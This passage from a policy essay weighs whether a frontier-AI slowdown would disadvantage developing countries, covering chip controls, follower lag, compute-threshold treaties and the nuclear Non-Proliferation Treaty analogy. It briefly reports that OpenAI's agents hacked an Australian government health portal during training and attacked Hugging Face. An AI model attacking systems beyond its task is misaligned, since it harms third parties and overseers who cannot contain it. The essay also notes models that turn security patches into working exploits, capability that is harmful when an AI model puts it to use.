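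The statement does not mention a slowdown. That is little evidence of what the members would think of one, because the employees published their letter three weeks later and Amodei his essay two months later. The statement does show how they would approach one. They accepted principles such as safety and human oversight, "accompanied by concrete support to ensure that all countries can implement them". This is a milder version of their argument from Article 4.7 of the climate convention, which makes their own efforts depend on rich countries' payments. They also asked for respect for "national circumstances" and "policy space". They asked for voluntary finance and did not invoke CBDR, which some scholars have proposed applying to AI.

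The dialogue's co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, and recurring themes included closing the divide between countries, building capacity, and protecting children and human rights. The summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027, which gives governments time to decide what they think about pacing.

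African and Latin American positions are similar. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. The Media Online's *Why Africa’s AI moment is a strategic lever* (2026) describes a report by the software company SAS Institute and the Global Center on AI Governance that warned that without investment Africa could end up as a consumer of imported AI. SAS sells AI software, so it has an interest in that investment. Prashad, who has no such interest, reached a similar conclusion in Beijing. According to 中国新闻网's *学者谈人工智能普惠发展* (2026), he said poorer countries should move up the value chain through collective self-reliance, not merely supply the AI industry with copper, lithium and other materials.

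These speakers are objecting to exclusion. They want more of the technology, and a slowdown might help by giving their countries time to catch up. The ladder-kicking charge is that the slowdown itself is the obstacle. The two complaints are easy to confuse. In late September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of developing countries in New York that "Our right to industrialise must not be denied". That line could be used to attack Amodei, but Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar urges Global South* reported that he was speaking about trade. On AI he said only that it must not create new divides, and that developing countries should take part in decisions that affect them.

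### China's accusation

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about it. The spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, more bluntly accused Amodei of trying "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage the blogger Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

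This is a complaint about motive, which critics usually have to infer from conduct, but Anthropic says openly that it wants to hold back Chinese AI. In a paper about competition with China in 2028, Anthropic argued that if the United States and its allies tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Chhabra (2025), presenting the company's views to a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

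The evidence does not show that the slowdown is a device for holding other countries back. The chip controls are older than the slowdown proposal, and Anthropic wanted them before anyone in the industry was talking about pacing. The two fit together mainly because a wider American lead leaves more room to slow down. Suppose that American companies are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans work at half speed for a year and the Chinese do not, the lead shrinks to six months. With a lead of 24 months, the Americans could work at half speed for two years and still be 12 months ahead. Amodei thinks a wider lead makes it safe to slow down, but Beijing sees the same plan as a request to stay behind.

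The New Indian Express column criticizes the plan more sharply. It uses a mathematical model from researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023. In the model, two rivals each choose whether to race or pause, depending on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The columnist placed Amodei's plan there and pointed out that the laggard in the model stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and that cutting off its chips does not have that effect. If the model is right, Amodei should have devoted less of his essay to chips and more to sharing evidence of danger with China.

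China also presents itself as the defender of other developing countries' right to choose. At the Geneva dialogue, its ambassador, Jia Guide, said that countries should be able to pick AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai that summer, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Chinese scholars make a more general argument in an academic article reprinted in HK01's *世界AI大會．二｜西方敘事下 南南合作是全球南方訴求實現機制* (2026), which says that Western rules concentrate on controlling risk, while poorer countries need development first. Its main example is the EU's AI Act, whose safety requirements are harder to meet for companies without lawyers and testing staff. That complaint is fair, but it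 concerns the burden of regulation rather than a slowdown, and the article first appeared before the calls for pacing.

China has a commercial interest here too. The Associated Press noted that Chinese companies' models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Many developing countries would therefore lose more if Chinese companies slowed down than if American ones did. Aakrit Vaish, an Indian technology investor, told TechCrunch that restrictions on some foreign models in India could push start-ups there towards open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

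Suspicion of the advocates' motives is also common in the United States. Karpf (2026), an American commentator on the technology industry, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. Karpf agreed that competition was dangerous, but he did not want the leading companies to police themselves. Trump found the request odd and asked whether any business leaders had ever wanted rules that could ruin their own companies. In reply, The New Indian Express cited George Stigler, an American economist who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts a small newcomer more than the leader.

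### Who has the chips

The distribution of computing power gives developing countries better grounds for suspicion than anything Amodei wrote. In 2025 Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry, compiled a list of the world's large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power on the list, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries, including Japan and those in Europe, about 10 per cent. The list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the shares are approximate. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the capacity, twice their share in 2019. An Oxford University study that year found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

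This concentration is partly a matter of money. With public debt already high, most developing countries cannot afford to compete by subsidising an AI industry, as the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues, and would do better to encourage businesses to adopt AI. But in January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration also tried to settle by regulation how many chips each country could have. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion divided the world into three tiers:

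| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost none |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia, but also Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 per country up to 2027, or double for a government that signed an agreement with Washington |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo | In effect, a ban |

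The chips in the table are Nvidia H100s or their equivalent. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the national cap, which spared most universities and small companies, and certain approved data centre operators could import more. Even so, a country in the middle tier could import half as many chips over three years as xAI had already installed at one site. The cap was the same for every country in the tier, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Iceland, with fewer than 400,000. Agarwal and Narain objected in 1991 to blaming countries for emissions without accounting for population, and the chip rule made the same mistake.

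American officials wanted the caps because Chinese buyers were obtaining banned chips through other countries, and a worldwide limit would make this harder. But the policy resembled ladder-kicking more than any proposal for pacing AI does, because it let the richest allies buy freely and rationed nearly every developing country, whether or not that country had done anything wrong.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", and those countries saw it much the same way. But the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* expected a replacement that would keep the idea of American control over where companies build AI infrastructure, probably through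 a worldwide licensing system. A government that has been through this has good reason to ask whether a future limit on training large models would come with another list of countries.

### The Southern case for caution

People in developing countries have also argued the opposite, that their governments should want more caution about AI. The case resembles the one that small island states make about warming. A country without a frontier company earns little from the race and has no influence over its safety, but the effects of an accident would cross borders. According to CNA, OpenAI's agents have already hacked an Australian government health data portal during internal training in which Australia had no part. A poor country would find it harder to repel such an attack and to recover from it. The pandemic suggests that poor countries would also wait longer for help in a global disaster.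 At the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

In their 2023 paper *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape An Outcome?*, Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, three researchers connected with the ILINA Program in Kenya, criticised the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter in preventing an AI catastrophe. They argued that countries such as India and Singapore, and coalitions of smaller ones, could have real influence, partly because of how companies build and use advanced models and partly because developing countries have shaped international rules before. The ozone fund's board, on which developing countries hold half the seats, supports the point about international rules.

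South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed at the September 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi that the group set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*. The leaders' final declaration covered wider access to AI and risks such as cybercrime, disinformation and data leaks, but it did not call for any restraint in frontier AI development.

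In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), the journalist Mithun MK urged India to open talks with the United States and China on a temporary pacing agreement, with independent inspectors and a fixed review date. He argued that countries without frontier AI companies deserved a say "before they absorb the disruption". But he added that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. It would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy", he wrote, unless India paired it with wider access, public computing power and systems in local languages.

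That sentence seems to be the closest anyone in this debate has come to using List's ladder image, and its author supports a pause. Officials and commentators in developing countries appear to use the image openly against an AI slowdown only rarely, at least in English. In 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to license powerful models, some American critics accused him of pulling up the ladder behind him. The charge may become more common, because the climate version spread only after governments had begun to negotiate limits.

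A politician who wanted to make the charge could cite public opinion. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar gap, with 57 per cent of people in emerging economies willing to trust AI systems and 39 per cent in advanced ones. Ipsos interviews people online, so its respondents in poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the general population. Neither result measures support for a slowdown, since someone can like a translation app and still want its makers to be careful. In the Melbourne study, 70 per cent of people across all the countries thought that AI needed regulation.

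## Where does the comparison between emissions and AI hold, and where does it fail?

With both emissions and AI, a few countries do most of the dangerous activity while everyone shares the danger. But the two differ in most of the details that climate negotiators relied on to set unequal duties. Past AI development has left no stock of harm that anyone could divide among countries. A limit on frontier models would take little away from most poor countries today. Letting a country comply late could also be much riskier for AI than for emissions.

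### Is there a debt from the past?

Scientists can estimate each country's share of the warming so far, but nobody can make a similar estimate for AI. A model from 2020 does no further damage once its owner switches it off, and advocates of a slowdown mostly fear systems that companies have not built yet.

AI also has no equivalent of the carbon budget, because an American training run does not use up an allowance that India might have wanted. Even if governments created such an allowance, Agarwal and Narain's equal shares per person would not work. A family can cook with its share of a carbon budget, but its share of training compute would be too small to use. California's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for each person alive, which an H100 chip can perform in 12 seconds.

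Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, do accumulate as emissions do, because a company cannot take a model back once it has published it. But assigning responsibility for past releases would not help the developing countries' case, because Chinese companies would bear much of it, along with Meta.

Some people in developing countries argue instead that companies built AI with the South's data, labour and minerals. The data claim is the weakest of the three. A columnist in Kenya's The Star (2026) writes that developing countries do not want to be "suppliers of raw data for overseas companies". Yet the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) shows that a few languages dominate the text used to train models, and the Chinese scholars interviewed in China Daily's *AI can speed up development of Global South* (2026) complain that developing countries' languages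 and cultures are under-represented in it. Both complaints can be true, since Indians and Nigerians write a great deal of English online. But a company that used hardly any Swahili text owes Swahili speakers little for it, and they would gain more from a model trained on more Swahili than from compensation.

The labour claim is stronger. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers took home less than 2 dollars an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, work that OpenAI needed to make ChatGPT less toxic. Those workers have a good claim to better pay and psychological care from their employer and its client. Labour law can address that claim without giving states unequal duties.

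Developing countries produce and sell several of the minerals that AI hardware needs, so minerals are a matter of trade. The complaint is that the price is low and the profitable refining happens elsewhere, but it applies just as much to telephones and electric cars.

All of this gives poor countries an argument for a share of AI's income, but it does not show that the leading countries have done damage that they must now repair. The Rio Declaration also bases unequal duties on capacity, and that reason applies to AI regardless of past harm. The leading companies have the money and the expertise, and they are creating most of the risk now.

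### What would a frontier limit take away?

A limit on emissions affects how people cook, travel and light their homes, whereas a limit on frontier models would directly bind perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. How much poor countries would lose from the latter depends on whether they gain more from using AI or from building it.

The World Bank advises governments to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to build frontier models. It expects adaptation to bring the largest gains. Most developing countries cannot realistically build frontier models soon, because the leading companies' planned infrastructure spending for 2026 exceeds the entire economic output of many countries.

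The World Bank's examples show why it values adaptation. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests, because it had learned what doctors do in places like Los Angeles. AI weather forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their crops, while others saved up to $560 each. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators. Governments in poorer countries overwhelmingly use predictive AI of this sort, which makes forecasts or assigns scores and is much simpler than a frontier model. *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) quotes Indermit Gill, then the bank's chief economist, as saying that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

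The evidence of gains is weaker than this enthusiasm suggests. The bank concedes that it is hard to find definitive proof that AI is speeding up growth or improving services on a large scale. Only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. By April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. The main obstacles to wider use are a lack of electricity, internet access, skills and data. The Center for Global Development argues that too little effort goes into reaching Africans through text messages and ordinary voice calls, which work today, while new infrastructure takes years. Slowing frontier AI development would not make any of these obstacles worse.

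Friedrich List argued against similar advice in 1841. Germans could buy British cloth without owning a mill, but List held that the power to produce wealth matters more than the wealth itself. The bank has also been wrong about this kind of question before. In the late 1960s it judged a large steelworks in South Korea premature, but South Korea built one anyway with Japanese money, and it became one of the most successful in the world.

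Still, a frontier model is a poor equivalent of a steelworks, because a steelworks runs for decades and a frontier model usually falls behind within months. A limit at the frontier would also leave plenty of room to build beneath it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of California's threshold. India's Sarvam and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon could keep building smaller models and learn a great deal from them.

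The ladder-kicking charge would be much stronger against a limit on open-weight models. Developers in poorer countries build on these models, as the teams behind Southeast Asia's SEA-LION and Latin America's Latam-GPT did. The World Bank reports that the open share of newly released notable models has fallen steadily since 2020, and warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. A safety rule that ended open releases would take away what the bank recommends and, like an emissions limit, would affect clinics, farms and small firms.

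### Would advanced AI remove the ladder itself?

Some writers turn the charge around and argue that AI itself will stop poor countries from climbing. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* describes AI as pulling up the old ladder of trade-led development. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) explains how this might happen. South Korea's income per person rose from 67 dollars in 1953 to about 33,000 in 2020, and it began by exporting simple goods that its workers made cheaply. A garment worker who earns 3 dollars a day can compete with one who earns 150, even after shipping costs. Along the way, workers and managers learn skills that they take into other industries. If machines do the work, low wages no longer attract buyers, and fewer people learn these skills.

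Service jobs are the most exposed to AI. Kenya hopes to create a million jobs in call centres and similar work over five years, while forecasters expect India's outsourcing industry to lose perhaps half a million jobs in three. Factory jobs may follow more slowly, as automation makes factories more expensive to set up. Some experts predict that Bangladesh could lose up to 60 per cent of its garment jobs within 15 years, although the article notes that there is little concrete evidence yet of AI's effect on manufacturing.

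The data so far are less alarming. According to the World Bank, ChatGPT has displaced many more jobs in high-income countries than in poorer ones. In developing countries, employment has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, but the bank sees growing pressure on countries that sell call-centre and back-office work. Its figures describe the effects of today's tools, while the article in AI Frontiers is mostly about systems that could fully replace remote employees, so the two are compatible.

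If the pessimists are right, a country like Kenya has an economic reason as well as a safety reason to want a slowdown. But the benefit would depend on how long the delay lasted. South Korea needed about fifty years to climb the development ladder, and Amodei was asking for an extra year or two of safety research. A short pause would give a government some time to retrain call-centre workers, but not enough to build an export industry. It also wouldn't affect the models that companies already sell, which may be good enough to answer many customers' calls.

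### How far behind are the followers?

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers often use open-weight models to measure how far the rest of the world trails the leading American companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have also published estimates.

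| Who measured | What they measured | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |

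These figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the followers will need to reach today's best. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's general index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Three days after Moonshot's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Moonshot had gained 3.4 points in the previous twelve weeks, so at that pace it needed about six more months to reach OpenAI's score, and the leading score was still rising.

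It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in earlier cyber tests and a shorter one for GLM-5.2, but Epoch's average for general ability was about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in the first part of 2026. In May, Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that ten weeks later Moonshot had a model that rivalled the best released American ones on important tests. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, so the true gap is probably larger.

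The followers have kept up with much less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One reason is distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation makes the last and most expensive stretch of catching up cheaper, so every American advance gives Chinese companies another strong model to distill. Sequoia invests in American AI companies, but it credits the Chinese ones with excellent researchers and substantial computing power.

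### Would a slowdown close the gap or freeze it?

A simple model helps with this question. Measure progress in months, so that one month of progress is what the leaders achieve in a normal month. Suppose that followers are six months behind, that they make 0.4 months of progress a month on their own, and that they gain more by copying when there is more to copy:

follower's speed = 0.4 + 0.1 × distance behind the best model they can copy

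With a six-month gap, this gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so followers normally keep pace with the leaders. The numbers are invented to fit the present lag, and only the direction of the results matters. After one year:

| What happens | Progress by followers (months) | Distance behind the leaders (months) |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 6 |
| Leaders go at half speed and followers carry on | 9.5 | 2.5 |
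| Leaders go at half speed and followers never needed to copy | 12 | 0 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 6 | 6 |
| Leaders keep training but release nothing | 7 | 11 |

A slowdown that binds only the leaders helps the followers catch up, even though it leaves them with less to copy and somewhat weaker models. If it binds everyone, the order stays as it is, as Mithun MK feared. The gap is still six months of progress at the old pace, but at half speed the followers need a year to cover it.

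The last row shows the worst outcome for followers, and safety advocates should dislike it too. If a company stops selling new models but keeps training them, it looks cautious to outsiders while its lead grows from 6 months to 11. Developing countries that suspect a slowdown would protect the leaders would therefore have good reason to ask for inspections of training as well as limits on releases.

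The gap between leading and following AI developers affects a country with no developer of its own mainly through prices. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Hospitals and farmers there gain when a follower's cheap model is almost as good as the leader's, and any slowdown that keeps followers close preserves that benefit.

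### When is it dangerous to be late?

The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and climate agreements have allowed even longer delays. This was reasonable because the harm a late country does is roughly proportional to its size. If a country of 50 million people emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year, ten extra years add 1 billion tonnes. Scientists estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 degrees, so the delay adds less than a two-thousandth of a degree.

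The harm from AI does not depend on a country's size in this way. A company with a few hundred employees in a small country could cause as much damage as one in California if it had enough chips or could copy a powerful enough model. Suppose that ten companies in the world can build a dangerous system, and that each has some yearly chance p of causing a disaster:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

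If safeguards cut each company's risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and all ten companies adopt them, the total risk is about 1 per cent. Exempting one company nearly doubles the total, to 1.9 per cent, wherever that company is based.

A country without such a company, however, adds nothing to this sum, and a grace period for it would be harmless. A grace period is dangerous if the country's developers could reach the dangerous level before it ends. If leading American models are already dangerous, a lag of four to eight months means that Chinese companies will reach that level within a year, and a ten-year grace period for China would defeat the purpose. Ghana or Bolivia could have ten years without much risk, as long as nobody moved in to use the exemption. That condition matters because a foreign company can rent a data centre from thousands of miles away. American senators feared in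 1997 that factories would move to countries without emissions limits, and training runs are easier to move than factories.

Exemptions from a limit on frontier AI are therefore safest to give to the countries that have the least use for them. Grace periods would be more valuable for duties on everyday uses of AI, such as testing a hospital's diagnostic tool or reporting how a ministry uses its software. If a Kenyan clinic starts complying three years late, the harm stays mostly in Kenya, and Kenyans can decide whether to accept it.

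Some argue that followers are not very dangerous even when they are close, because they repeat what leaders did some months earlier, and by then defenders may have had time to prepare. OpenAI's agents, not a follower's, carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But defenders have little time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in its cyber tests, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. A critic quoted by The Next Web pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

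Followers may also take fewer precautions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones. If that is right, open-weight developers already have a grace period of a kind, although nobody designed it to help poor countries.

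### China on both sides

China's status as both a developing country and a major power is awkward in climate talks and more so for AI. Its emissions per person since 1850 are far below America's, so it has an argument for lighter climate duties. A measure of AI on which China looks like a typical developing country is much harder to find. Its companies make the best open-weight models and trail the leading developers by months, while most G77 countries have no frontier developer.

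Chinese officials could reply that their companies are short of chips, which is true compared with the United States. But China has about 17 per cent of the world's people and had about 15 per cent of the computing power on Epoch's 2025 list of large clusters, so it has nearly the share it would get under the equal-shares method that Agarwal and Narain used for carbon. American export controls are the main cause of the shortage, and removing them would address it more directly than an exemption from safety rules.

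China has already accepted ordinary duties in trade by promising in 2025 to seek no new special treatment in World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations. Its premier, Li Qiang, announced this at a United Nations meeting on 23 September and called China a "responsible major developing country", according to China Daily's *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations* (2025). Special treatment can include longer deadlines, lighter commitments and help building capacity. The WTO does not legally define a developing country, so members declare the status themselves. Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* explains that China can no longer demand lighter obligations in new agreements.

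China's decision not to seek new special treatment at the WTO removed something that had long annoyed Washington, as Fortune's *China to stop claiming special WTO benefits that rankled U.S* (2025) noted. China kept the privileges it already had, and the promise covers only trade. Even so, China's mission to the WTO presented the decision as evidence of a major developing country's commitment, according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO*. A government that wants credit for this in trade would find it harder to explain why it needs a grace period in AI, where it is second in the world.

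The other members of the G77 have mixed interests in whether China is exempt. China gives the bloc influence, and its companies supply many of the open models that developers in the other countries adapt. But the United States would almost certainly reject an AI agreement that exempted China, as the Senate rejected the idea for emissions, and a slowdown without China would protect nobody for long. If the exemption went to every country without a frontier developer, China would share the heavier duties with the United States, and the rest of the G77 would lose its strongest negotiator on the issue where its interests differ most from China's.

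## What could differentiated duties or compensation look like in an AI slowdown?

An AI slowdown could treat countries unequally in several ways. Governments could limit only the largest training runs, which few countries attempt. Countries that accept a limit could receive guaranteed use of AI, shared computing power, part of AI companies' profits, or money for basic equipment and training. They could also get votes on when the limit starts and ends. Researchers, campaigners and UN officials have proposed versions of all of these, but hardly anyone has proposed them as compensation for a slowdown.

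### Limits that bind only the leaders

A limit can fall mainly on the leading countries without naming them. Governments choose a compute threshold, the number of operations above which a training run becomes illegal, and the rule constrains anyone with enough computing power to reach it. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold like this to impose lighter duties. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally test it for serious risks and report accidents, wherever the company is based.

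Draft treaties generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress, possibly for decades, towards AI much better than humans at every kind of thinking. Nobody could start a new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would need none.

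The table compares that threshold with one a hundred times higher, 10²⁶, which only the largest known training runs have passed. It shows what would happen to a new project of the same size as each of these:

| Training run | Country | Operations | Limit at 10²⁶ | Limit at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | United States | 5 × 10²⁶ | Stopped | Stopped |
| Sarvam's planned model, if it uses all its parameters at each step | India | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Stopped | Stopped |
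| Mistral Large 2 | France | 2 × 10²⁵ | Allowed | Stopped |
| Sarvam's planned model, if it uses a tenth of them | India | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Allowed | Stopped |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | China | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | Stopped |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | United States | 5 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | Stopped |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | Stopped |
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | Stopped |
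| A small model for a national language | Any | 4.8 × 10²² | Allowed | Allowed with approval |

The figures for gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 come from Scher and colleagues, and those for Grok 4, Mistral and Moonshot are Epoch AI estimates. The rest are calculated using the rule operations = 6 × parameters × tokens, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens for the small model.

The higher limit answers the complaint about motive well, because the countries asking for restraint would give up the most. It also has little effect on poorer countries, and it doesn't rely on promises to pay them that could be broken. The difficulty is in Washington. On these figures, a limit at 10²⁶ would stop xAI but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, and American senators would see it as the kind of treaty they voted against in 1997.

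The lower limit binds China too, but it also stops projects in India and the Emirates. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would end America's technological lead, so it is hard to describe as a plan to protect that lead. It would still considerably affect countries trying to build their own models.

The rules below 10²⁴ could cause more resentment than the ban itself. A university in Nigeria that wanted to train the small model in the last row would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. It would also have to let the coalition's staff examine all its code and training data. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Adapting an open model with 70 billion parameters to local languages, using 300 billion tokens of new text, would take about 1.3 × 10²³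 operations. That is over the limit, although the World Bank advises poorer countries to do this kind of adaptation. The coalition's staff could grant exceptions for activities they considered safe, but the United States or China could veto any exception.

A threshold that spares poorer countries at first may not do so for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit at the same rate:

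limit after n years = starting limit ÷ 3ⁿ

A limit that starts at 10²⁶ falls to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, low enough to stop even the smaller version of Sarvam's model. After three years it is 3.7 × 10²⁴ and stops Kimi K2.5. An Indian government that accepted the first limit because it affected only Americans would have good reason to ask how low the limit would be by the third year. Scher and colleagues try to stop the fall by restricting research into better methods, which they admit is "normally a bad idea". The restrictions would also apply to researchers in countries with no frontier company.

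### The nuclear bargain

Governments have traded access for restraint before, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other members give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. They receive two promises in return:

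- Under Article IV, every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help must cooperate in developing it, with particular attention to the needs of developing areas.
- Under Article VI, all members undertake to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with the effect of the limit, since a country can have nuclear power stations and hospital isotopes without the bomb. Article VI deals with the motive, because the five nuclear-armed states the treaty recognises promise to give something up as well, but it sets no deadline and no numbers. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when governments signed the treaty in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended.

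India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats objected that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons merely because they had tested them before a certain date. The best-known version of this complaint is "Against Nuclear Apartheid", which Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to India's prime minister, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, after India's second round of tests. He asked why nuclear weapons should make the five more secure but be dangerous in India's hands.

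India's history also shows what can go wrong with the access half of the bargain. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporters of nuclear technology then formed a group to restrict their sales. In 2008, under American pressure, they exempted India from a central part of those restrictions, although it had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor given up its weapons. Countries that had joined the treaty and gone without nuclear weapons had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

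Several proposals for AI borrow from this model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), draw on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes that only countries with certified rules for frontier AI be allowed to import advanced chips. That would give countries a strong reason to join, but to Brazil or Kenya it might look much like the Biden administration's three tiers. The main difference is that a country could qualify by regulating, so the system would depend on who did the certifying.

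Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure as incentives to join. Their preamble, modelled on the NPT's, also mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but a preamble does not oblige anyone to provide that access.

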